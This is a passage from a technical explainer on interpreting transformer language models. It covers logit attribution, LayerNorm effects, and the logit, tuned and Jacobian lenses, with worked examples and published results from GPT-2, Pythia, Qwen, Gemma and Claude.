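where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model's final logit difference is $d \cdot h_L / s$. Since $h_L$ is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers added, this becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{s}\Big[\, d\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big(d\cdot a_k + d\cdot m_k\big) \Big] .$$

Each term is the amount one component added directly to the preference for "le". LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, which we can do separately for each term, and adds a learned shift, which contributes a constant.

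If one divides every earlier state by the same $s$, the layer curve is $\Delta_\ell = d \cdot h_\ell / s$, and each step is

$$\Delta_\ell - \Delta_{\ell-1} = \frac{d\cdot a_\ell + d\cdot m_\ell}{s} .$$

The step at layer $\ell$ is therefore the sum of what that layer's heads and MLP add along $d$. A rise from 4 to 7 might come from one head that adds 3, or from a head that adds 5 and an MLP that subtracts 2. A step near zero may likewise come from two large contributions that cancel.

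The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, measures the logit difference between two names in GPT-2 Small. After "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Across eight such prompts, the logit difference stays near zero until layer 7. Attention layer 9 then adds almost all of it, mostly through two heads. Attention layers 10 and 11 reduce it, and each contains one head that strongly favours the wrong name. A plot of the logit difference by layer shows only the net changes, not the contributions of individual heads.

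Attribution can also trace the contributions back to individual words of the prompt. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence beginning "A report about the Impressionists" as an example. GPT-2 Small gives "has" a probability of 2.2 percent and "have" 0.1 percent, a logit difference of 3.1. Other tokens receive 97.7 percent of the probability, so this choice would barely be visible on a probability plot.

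An attention block's output is a sum over the positions it reads from, so the amount each position added to the logit difference between "has" and "have" can be calculated at each layer. The resulting table has one row per layer and a final row of totals, with colour marking the words that raised or lowered "has" relative to "have". It shows the model relying on "report", the singular noun that governs the verb, although the plural "Impressionists" is closer to the verb.

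In the middle layers, the state at "report" also contains information from other words. Ferrando and colleagues estimate how much of each state comes from each input word and divide the credit in proportion. If two positions add 10 and 4 logits to a prediction, and a word makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, that word receives $10 \cdot \tfrac12 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 6$ logits. On several grammatical tests, the method's explanations matched the words that determine the correct form more closely than explanations based on gradients or on deleting words. This makes the method plausible, but a model could also use words that don't determine the correct form.

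Attribution to a single logit is harder to interpret than attribution to a difference. In the forbidden-word experiment, Rana found that on prompts where the forbidden word was a very likely answer, the layer-27 MLP added 12.4 to the word's logit when the model used it and 9.7 when it didn't. The MLP may have added part of that increase to many other tokens' logits too, and that part would not have made the word more likely.

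### The normalization factor

The exact match between steps and contributions depends on using one divisor throughout. TransformerLens does this, but the standard logit lens divides each state by its own size, $s_\ell$. With $\Delta_\ell = d\cdot h_\ell/s_\ell$, the step becomes

$$\Delta_\ell - \Delta_{\ell-1} = \frac{d\cdot a_\ell + d\cdot m_\ell}{s_\ell} - \Delta_{\ell-1}\Big(1 - \frac{s_{\ell-1}}{s_\ell}\Big) .$$

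The last term is how much the existing difference shrinks as the state grows. With growth of 4.5 percent per layer, as in GPT-2 XL, a difference of 4 falls by 0.17 in a layer that writes nothing along $d$. Published curves may use different divisors, so comparing two of them requires checking which divisor each one uses.

Holding the divisor fixed can cause a large error. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues subtracted the head's output from the final state, recomputed the normalization and measured the change in the correct token's logit. On average, direct logit attribution's estimate of this change was off by 49 percent of the change's typical size. The error is probably smaller for logit differences. If two tokens have logits of 18 and 15, a 1 percent change in the divisor moves the first logit by about 0.18 but the difference by only about 0.03.

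A component's direct effect, even when computed exactly, leaves out its influence through later layers. If a head affects the output only by changing where a later head attends, its direct effect is zero, which is one reason attribution and patching can disagree.

### Neurons that change only the confidence

Some neurons affect the logits almost entirely through the final LayerNorm's divisor. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied these "entropy neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The neurons are in the last MLP and have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits through the unembedding matrix, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm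 divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

If this raises the divisor by 25 percent, logits of 12 and 5 become 9.6 and 4. "le" still ranks above "la", but it is now about 270 times as probable instead of 1,097 times.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average activation, once letting the divisor respond and once holding it constant. Holding it constant greatly changed the effect on the model's loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for randomly chosen ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Direct logit attribution would have missed these neurons because it holds the divisor constant. Entropy neurons also appeared in the Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and LLaMA2 models, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same ones before and after post-training.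 Baroni and colleagues found that fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their average raised the loss of GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves a logit difference unchanged, but multiplying every logit by the same factor scales the difference too. A drop in the difference from 7 to 5.6 at the last layer may therefore mean that the model has become less confident in general, with no new evidence for "la". If so, the differences between unrelated pairs of tokens should shrink by about the same factor.

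Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons can change the logit difference between two tokens when one is much more common than the other, as "a" is compared with "an". A late shift towards "a" may therefore occur because "a" is more common, and have nothing to do with the noun that follows.

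### Averaging over prompts

Most published curves average over many prompts, which can hide a strong preference if the correct answer varies but the order of subtraction stays the same. In the TransformerLens example, GPT-2 Small correctly favours "Mary" by 3.337 when John gives the bag, and "John" by 3.202 when Mary gives it. "Mary" minus "John" is therefore 3.337 for the first prompt and −3.202 for the second, and the average is 0.07. A layer curve built this way would stay near zero at every layer. The same happens with "le" minus "la" on a balanced set of masculine and feminine nouns.

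Subtracting the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's on each prompt avoids the false zero. Let $c$ be the model's preference for the correct name and $b$ a constant bias towards "Mary". "Mary" minus "John" is then $b + c$ on the first prompt, where "Mary" is correct, and $b - c$ on the second, where "John" is correct. Averaging these cancels $c$ and leaves only the bias. If we average correct minus incorrect instead, $b$ cancels and the result is $c$, here 3.27. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) pairs each prompt with a negated version and records the correct answer for each, so the difference can be calculated as correct minus incorrect on both.

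Swapped pairs also remove biases unrelated to the prompt. GPT-2 Small's final LayerNorm always adds about 1 logit to "John" relative to "Mary", so a lens that includes it shows this offset at every layer. These biases can be large. With the names Dan and Sid, the correct name's logit is higher than the other's by 1.72 when the correct name is "Dan" and by 5.28 when it is "Sid".

Averaging the correct-minus-incorrect difference can also hide a constant preference for one article. A model that always prefers "la" by 4 logits scores 4 on feminine nouns and −4 on masculine ones, which again averages to zero. This zero is accurate as a measure of agreement, but a model with no preference would also average zero. Separate curves for the two genders would distinguish these cases.

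Averaging over prompts can also change a curve's shape. Suppose that the logit difference jumps from 0 to 5 at a single layer on each of ten prompts: layer 11 on the first prompt, layer 12 on the second, and so on up to layer 20. The average rises by 0.5 per layer, although no individual prompt shows a gradual rise.

Cancellation may be uncommon in practice. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) found that in two Qwen2.5 models, individual representations shifted strongly while their average barely changed in under 0.3 percent of observations. But milder masking was frequent. Among the tenth of observations with the largest individual shifts, 35 percent in the 3B model and 22 percent in the 7B model were not in the top tenth when measured by the average.

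## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens can miss a preference for "la" over "le" if an earlier layer stores it along a different direction from the one the unembedding matrix uses. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are meant to correct for this by multiplying the state by a matrix before unembedding it.

An invented model whose residual stream holds only two numbers is enough to show the idea. Let the "la" minus "le" readout be the first number, and let the state after some layer be (0, 1). A later layer adds three times the second number to the first, so the state becomes (3, 1) and the model ends with "la" ahead by 3. On the earlier state, the logit lens gives 0. But we can write the later layer as a matrix and apply it to the earlier state ourselves:

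$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\ 1\end{pmatrix} .$$

The readout is now 3. This matrix is the later layer's Jacobian, a table of its derivatives. The 3 in its top right corner means that raising the second input number by 1 raises the first output number by 3.

The later layers of a real model are nonlinear and bring in information from other words, so no single matrix reproduces them. Researchers can still look for a useful one in two ways. The tuned lens collects many early states and fits the matrix that best predicts the model's output from them. The Jacobian lens computes how small changes to the early state affect the final state and averages the results.

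These can give different answers. Suppose that the later layers add two more things to the first number. One is a constant 1 on every prompt. The other comes from another word through attention, and it is 2 whenever our second number is 1 and 0 whenever it is 0, because the two clues occur together in ordinary text. The model now ends at 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. A fitted lens learns that each unit of the second number goes with 5 units of output and that there is a constant of 1, so it gives 6. The Jacobian lens still gives 3, because changing the second number alone has no effect on the other word. If we then edit the other word so that it contributes nothing, the model ends at 4, but none of the readouts change:

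| | Logit lens | Fitted lens | Jacobian lens | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Other word edited | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The fitted lens predicts the output perfectly on ordinary text, but its reading of the state includes information that is stored elsewhere. The Jacobian lens measures only what the state itself contributes, and it predicts the output poorly.

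### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens from the logit lens in two steps. They first included a learned constant $b_\ell$ for the vector that the later layers add on nearly every prompt. Then they added a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to correct for the drift in coordinates between layers:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) .$$

A matrix followed by a constant is called an affine map. Each layer has its own, while the model's weights stay frozen.

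Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the average KL divergence

$$\sum_w p_w \log_2 \frac{p_w}{q_w} ,$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution over tokens and $q$ is the lens's. If the model gives "la" a probability of 0.8 and "le" 0.2, and the lens gives both 0.5, the penalty is about 0.28 bits. The target is the model's own output, even where the model is wrong. A probe that learns from correct answers might discover facts that the model never expresses, but the tuned lens gains nothing from doing so.

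Belrose and colleagues started every map at the identity, so the tuned lens equals the logit lens before training. They then trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. An alternative is to train a new unembedding matrix for every layer, but in the largest GPT-2 this takes 80 million parameters per layer instead of 2.6 million. Belrose and colleagues found that these matrices needed more training and often ended up with worse predictions.

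The tuned lens's predictions had lower perplexity than the logit lens's on every model tested, which means that they gave the actual next token a higher probability on average. The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families, along with GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest. The tuned lens also gives interpretable predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens fails, and removes most of the logit lens's bias towards particular tokens.

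The maps carry over well to states they were not trained on. In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer works at neighbouring layers with little loss in accuracy, though the loss grows as the statistics of the two layers' states diverge. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also works on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On a dataset of conversations, the LLaMA lens did about as well on Vicuna as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

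The choice of lens can change conclusions about the layer at which a model settles on an answer. Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer to a multiple-choice question stops changing, and correlated it with the point in training at which the model had settled on that answer. One would expect questions that take longer to learn to need more layers too. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, and it was stronger than with the logit lens on eight. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. With the logit lens alone, the questions learned later in that task would appear to tend to be settled in earlier layers.

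### A causal test of the tuned lens

A lens that predicts the output well may still rely on parts of the state that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues looked for the direction whose removal changes the tuned lens's output the most, then the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the state's component along it with the average over their dataset. They then removed each direction from the model's states and let the remaining layers run.

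At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. No direction tested had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model, but some had the reverse. Even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model uses some information that the lens doesn't capture.

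A direction could affect the lens's output and the model's output by a similar amount but push them towards different tokens. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of the state along the ten most influential directions with its value from another, randomly chosen text, and compared how the two outputs changed. The changes were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

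The fitted lens in the two-number example would also pass both tests. Lowering the second number from 1 to 0 lowers the lens's readout by 5 and the model's output by 3, so the direction is important in both and pushes both the same way. The tests are good evidence that the tuned lens uses directions the model uses, but they don't show that it gives each direction the right weight.

### Linear shortcuts

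In the same month as the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a simpler version. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through the 48-layer GPT-2, saved the states at one random position in each, and used linear regression to find the matrix $A$ that minimizes

$$\sum \lVert A\,h_\ell - h_L\rVert^2 .$$

The map has no constant term and is fitted to predict the final state rather than the final distribution. Fitting it takes much less computation than training the tuned lens. But squared error gives most weight to dimensions with large values, even if they have little effect on the logits, while the tuned lens's objective counts only errors that change the output.

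Until layer 44, the fitted matrix's top token matched the model's own top token more often than the direct readout's did, by more than 20 percentage points. In the early layers, the fitted matrix matched the model's choice 28 to 45 percent of the time. The gain was even larger in BERT, where the direct readout had close to zero accuracy in the first ten layers. For the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in" followed by a blank, the direct readout's predictions at layer 12 of 24 began with "cyclist" and "emergencies", while the fitted matrix gave "2009" and "2008". BERT's final choices were months, starting with "september".

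Yom Din and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and BERT often predict the final output in early layers. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence for GPT-2, because a fitted matrix can learn which output usually follows a given state. For example, it can predict "Obama" from a state that encodes little more than the word "Barack", regardless of how much the layers have computed about the rest of the sentence. A similar matrix for "la" and "le" might learn that one article is more common after a certain verb.

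### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens at Anthropic in July 2026. They wanted to find concepts that a model holds in its states and could put into words, even if it isn't about to say them. For layer $\ell$, the lens uses the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] ,$$

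where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ and $h_{L,t'}$ is the final state at the same position or a later one. Each entry gives the average change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. The readout is then

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell) .$$

With the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, this is the logit lens, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

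Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts, the positions where the change is made, and the positions where its effect appears. They do this because the Jacobian of a single prompt reflects both the concept in the state and how the model uses that concept in that prompt. For example, if a state represents France, pushing it further in that direction makes "Paris" more likely when the prompt is about the capital and "French" more likely when it is about the language. Over many unrelated texts, these specific effects should partly cancel, leaving the general tendency to make the model output "France".

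The computation uses backward passes, the procedure that training uses to find out how each internal number affects the loss. Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data. For each sequence, they

1. run the model forward and save the states at every layer and position;
2. pick one number of the final state, say the 17th, and run a backward pass from it at all 128 positions at once. For every earlier state, this gives the effect of a small change there on the sum of that number over all positions. Because of the causal mask, only the same position and later ones contribute;
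3. average the result over the positions of the earlier states, which gives row 17 of the matrix for every layer at once;
4. repeat this for every other number in the final state.

The last step is to average the matrices over all sequences. A model as wide as gpt-oss-120b would need 2,880 backward passes per sequence, though many can run together. In practice, far fewer sequences are enough. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, lenses computed from ten sequences recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit lens or the tuned lens. For that model, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the final layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

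Once $J_\ell$ has been computed, reading a state takes one extra matrix multiplication. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ also gives a direction in the residual stream for one token, and researchers can add that direction to a state or remove it.

An average derivative can differ greatly from the later layers' effect on a particular state. In the two-number model, suppose the later layer adds 3 to the first number for every unit by which the second exceeds 1, and adds nothing when the second is below 1. The derivative is 3 for states above this threshold and 0 for states below it. If half of all states lie above it, the average is 1.5. When the second number is 3, the layer adds 6, but the lens gives 4.5. When the second number is 1, the layer adds nothing, but the lens gives 1.5.

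Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured such errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they grow with distance from the final layer, which may be why the lens gives mostly noise in early layers. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lens works best between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. *U-Space* (2026) describes a variant called the R-lens, which uses a modified backward pass and gives cleaner readings in earlier layers.

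Yan and colleagues also prove that if the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear prediction. But the proof treats the final state as a function of the earlier state alone. In a transformer, the final state also depends on the states at other positions, so the Jacobian lens and regression can still differ. In the table above, regression gives the second number a slope of 5, while the derivative is 3. This gap comes from the correlation with the other word, so it remains even if every quantity is Gaussian.

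### Later tokens in the target

The logit lens and the tuned lens concern only the next token, while the Jacobian lens also counts a state's effects on every later position in the sequence. A high score for a token therefore means that the state makes the token more likely either next or at some later point. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of an earlier-layer state and a final state at the same position or after it, and only 128 of these pairs (1.6 percent) are at the same position. Those 128 pairs account for more than 1.6 percent of the result, because changing a state usually affects the output at its own position more than the output far away.

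*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but the model already retrieves the fact there, and attention can use it at later positions. A lens that takes later tokens into account can therefore show "basketball" at "Jordan", while a good next-token lens should not.

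The Jacobian lens adds together a state's effects on tokens at different positions, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know when a model chooses between "la" and "le". Suppose the next word is "le" and "la" will come five words later, before a feminine noun. The state may support both articles, each for its own position, so the lens's score for "la" minus its score for "le" could be near zero or even positive while the model gives "le" a much higher probability as the next token.

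Gurnee and colleagues tried a version of the Jacobian lens that counts only the effect on the same position and blocks the paths through other positions. This is the most natural version for a next-token decision, but according to the review, the single-position versions only mildly outperform the logit lens in the paper's tests, and the rest of the Jacobian lens's gain comes from later tokens. The review adds that when Gurnee and colleagues looked at examples, they still found the single-position readouts better than the logit lens's in the late middle layers.

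Yan and colleagues separated same-position effects from effects on later positions in Qwen3-8B. They counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, the lens ranks the actual next token first. The average was 0.94 layers for the ordinary Jacobian lens, 1.00 with only same-position effects, and 0.63 with only later positions. Leaving out the later positions hardly helped, and a lens that agrees with the next token for about one layer won't show much of how the choice forms. They also counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. This count fell from 18.7 to 17.1 with only same-position effects, and to 15.0 without them. On this model, at least, same-position effects also carry a good part of the information about concepts.

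A better filter kept only the pairs of positions with the strongest effects. Keeping the top 20 percent raised the concept score to 22.1. Yan and colleagues describe their work as in progress.

### The three lenses on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require Claude to infer an intermediate concept. They knew each concept in advance and made sure it appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. For example, one prompt requires the model to infer Mars to answer "red". They counted a concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, at a position chosen beforehand. They varied $k$ and combined the results into one score.

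The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and associations, but substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhyme, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but below 58 percent of the model's depth it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from 38 percent onward, though "Mars" appears further down its list at some layers.

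The test rules out the predicted output as a correct answer, so a lens that always showed the output would score zero, however accurate it was. The tuned lens's low score is therefore partly due to how the test is scored, but it still shows that a tuned-lens curve can skip a step. On the Mars prompt, someone looking only at the tuned lens would conclude that the model had its answer by 38 percent of its depth, but the state there may contain only enough information to guess that the answer will be a color and that red is likely.

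The review gives the same explanation. Regression finds the best prediction of the final state, including whatever the later layers will probably compute from the current state. A very small change to the current state does not trigger those computations, so the Jacobian mostly shows what the state already holds.

Gurnee and colleagues then intervened on the directions that each lens assigns to the intermediate concept. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction from the state changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction. In a second test, they swapped two concepts by measuring how much of each concept's direction the state contained and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. On a question about the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, exchanging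 "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across three sizes of Claude, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the answer matching the new concept substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer with its own small experiments, also describes the spider example.

The construction of the Jacobian lens doesn't guarantee that exchanging "spider" for "ant" will lead the model to look up how many legs an ant has. The lens is built from effects on the output, so its directions might be expected to have large effects there. But its matrix comes from averages over generic text, and the lookup requires later layers to use the swapped concept correctly.

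The ranking of the lenses reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens agrees best with the model's output at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens does worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, because the lens is not meant to anticipate the output. That's reasonable for finding intermediate concepts, but it's a drawback for plotting a next-token decision.

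### What the tuned lens adds in early layers

In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts of the tuned lens and the logit lens differ greatly, but the directions they assign to each token are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Comparing the directions involves only the matrix $A_\ell$, so the difference in readouts had to come from the constant $b_\ell$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant, the KL divergence between the two readouts fell to nearly zero.

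In these layers, then, the matrix has almost no effect, and the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens only because it adds the same vector on every prompt. This vector can improve predictions on average, for example by raising the scores of common tokens.

A tuned-lens curve may therefore start with "la" ahead of "le" on every prompt, before the model has processed anything relevant to the choice. One can check for this by comparing prompts that call for "la" with matched prompts that call for "le". If the early readout is the same for both, it comes from the constant. Averaging the correct-minus-incorrect difference over such pairs cancels most of this offset.

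The result may not hold for every model. Yom Din and colleagues used matrices without a constant, and these still did far better than the direct readout in GPT-2's early layers. One possible reason is that if all states share a large common component, a matrix can map that component to a fixed vector, which works much like adding a constant.

When Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the Jacobian lens to words of more than one token, they found more evidence that fitted lenses tend to show the final answer too early. The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as "black". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word would appear, and used the model's average state at that point to find a direction for the word. This "template lens" can show "blackmail" as a whole. But like the tuned lens, it relies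 on correlations, and it sometimes also gives the final answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step.

### Results on smaller models

Other researchers soon tried the Jacobian lens on open models. The review's author and two colleagues fitted it to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 sequences and reproduced several of the findings.

*J-Space* compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the lower layers give ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spider" is at the top from layer 22 to layer 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. "Been" and "a" are real candidates for the next token, but "spider" would be an odd word after "has", so the Jacobian lens is showing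 a concept here.

*JLence*, a reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, used a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The answer, "Paris", is also the next token. In Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers, "Paris" reaches first place at layer 25 in the Jacobian lens and at layer 31 in the logit lens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranks it below 50,000th in the middle layers.

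The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a state that represents the tower could make "Paris" more likely whatever the question is. The early rise of "Paris" therefore may not mean that the model chose its answer much earlier than the logit lens indicates. Changing the prompt to ask for the country's currency would help to test this. If "Paris" ranked just as high with that prompt, its early rise would have little to do with choosing the answer.

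The same project measured how often each lens's top token matches the model's. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens does at least as well as the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens does better in the 7B model, where it matches 10.7 percent of the time at layer 19 and the logit lens matches 2.7 percent, though both rates are low. It also does better in several layers of Gemma-2-9b. These results differ from the ranking on Claude, which also used KL divergence. KL divergence compares whole distributions, so a lens can match the top token more often and still be further from the model's output.

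### The failed replication on GPT-2

An independent attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium had much worse results. In checks, the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when given the identity matrix, and its derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the real network. The replication then compared the two lenses on 60 new prompts.

The first measure was the rank each lens gave the model's own top token. In GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. It typically placed the token in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens placed it between 1st and 43rd throughout. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens ranked the token higher than the logit lens did at one of 23 layers, by a single rank.

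The second measure was the probability each lens gave to each of the next five tokens in the text. The Jacobian lens should have had an advantage here because it takes later positions into account. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, however, it gave these tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. The gap in GPT-2 Medium was smaller but grew for tokens further ahead.

Computing the lens from 150 sequences instead of the original 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence, where GPT-2's states have unusually large values, narrowed the gap considerably but didn't close it.

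The loss on the model's own next token agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues report for Claude, so it isn't really a failure to replicate. More surprisingly, counting effects on later tokens doesn't make the lens good at predicting them, at least in GPT-2. The replication didn't test the original paper's main claim, that the lens reveals intermediate concepts. GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, which was developed on it.

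A possible cause, suggested by another test on GPT-2 Medium, is that the Jacobian strongly amplifies a few directions that mostly represent grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ brought the lens closer to the model's output at every layer. A large enough multiple turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens, so improvement up to the logit lens's level is little evidence about the Jacobian. At layer 12, however, the mixture did slightly better than the logit lens alone, so the Jacobian contributed something there.

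The replication also produced a false success. With all but the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries set to zero, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a lens can get a good rank without using the prompt. The same could happen with "la" and "le", which are among the most common words in French. Checking whether a lens's top tokens change from prompt to prompt can help detect this problem.

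### Which lens to use

In a plot of how a next-token choice forms, the tuned lens best shows when the final answer becomes predictable from the state. Matched prompts are needed to show how much of the early preference is constant, and the lens may show the answer before the model has computed it. The logit lens shows only whether the preference is already in the form that the output stage uses. If the preference is still in another form, the logit lens can give 0, as in the two-number example.

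The Jacobian lens is better suited to identifying which concept a state holds on the way to the answer, such as a noun's gender, or the noun itself before the model outputs its article. The relevant words are then "feminine" or "house" rather than "la". The lens's score for "la" combines effects on the next token with effects on later ones, and even the version limited to the same position averages over thousands of unrelated contexts. Testing whether a particular state pushes the model towards "la" on a given prompt requires changing that state and running the remaining layers.

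## How predictions change from the first layer to the last

Researchers commonly describe how a prediction develops in one of two ways. In the first, known as iterative inference, every layer does the same kind of work and moves the state a little closer to a good prediction. In the second, the layers do different jobs in a fixed order, and only the later ones work on the next token. Under iterative inference, a curve of "Rome" minus "Paris" should rise a little at most layers. Under the second view, the curve should stay flat while the earlier layers process the prompt's meaning, then rise once the later layers start to turn the result into a token.

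Belrose and colleagues' results on Pythia, described earlier, support the view that predictions form gradually. At every depth, the layer's update points slightly towards a lower loss, and removing any single layer after the first does little harm.

### Four stages

The best-known case for stages comes from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted each layer in turn, and also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models mostly kept between 72 and 95 percent of their original accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. That alone would fit gradual refinement, but the damage was very uneven. Intervening on the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Together with other measurements, which also covered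 Microsoft's Phi models, this led them to propose four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads put more of their weight on the previous five tokens here than they do later.
2. **Feature engineering.** Up to about the middle, the model collects information about the text. Probes improve quickly, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
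3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, the MLPs contain more and more "prediction neurons", which strongly raise the logits of a few tokens. Their number peaks at around 85 percent of the model's depth. As they appear, the logit lens readout starts to approach the output quickly.
4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, "suppression neurons", which strongly lower the logits of a few tokens, outnumber the prediction neurons.

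"Ensembling" means that the contributions of many neurons combine to produce the output. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons did better than those that used only one. The term "sharpening" doesn't fit every model, since the entropy of the readout rises again in the last layers of some Pythia models.

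The boundary between the second and third stages depends heavily on the logit lens. A flat curve in the first half may mean that the model has no prediction yet, or that it stores one in a form the unembedding matrix doesn't decode. Counting neurons doesn't fully avoid this problem. Lad and colleagues classify a neuron by multiplying its output vector by the same matrix, so they would miss a middle-layer neuron that promotes a token in other coordinates. They also warn that the stages overlap and that averages over many tokens can hide different patterns for particular kinds of token.

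The two views are more compatible than they seem. Belrose and colleagues found that a layer's update aligns only weakly with the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so a layer can improve the prediction slightly while mostly adding information for later layers to use.

### Early guesses

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes the early layers as "statistical guessers". The paper applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as they continued Wikipedia passages. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced most of these common guesses and nearly all guesses of rare tokens. On this account, the early layers predict frequent words because they lack context, and later layers replace those words with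 ones that fit.

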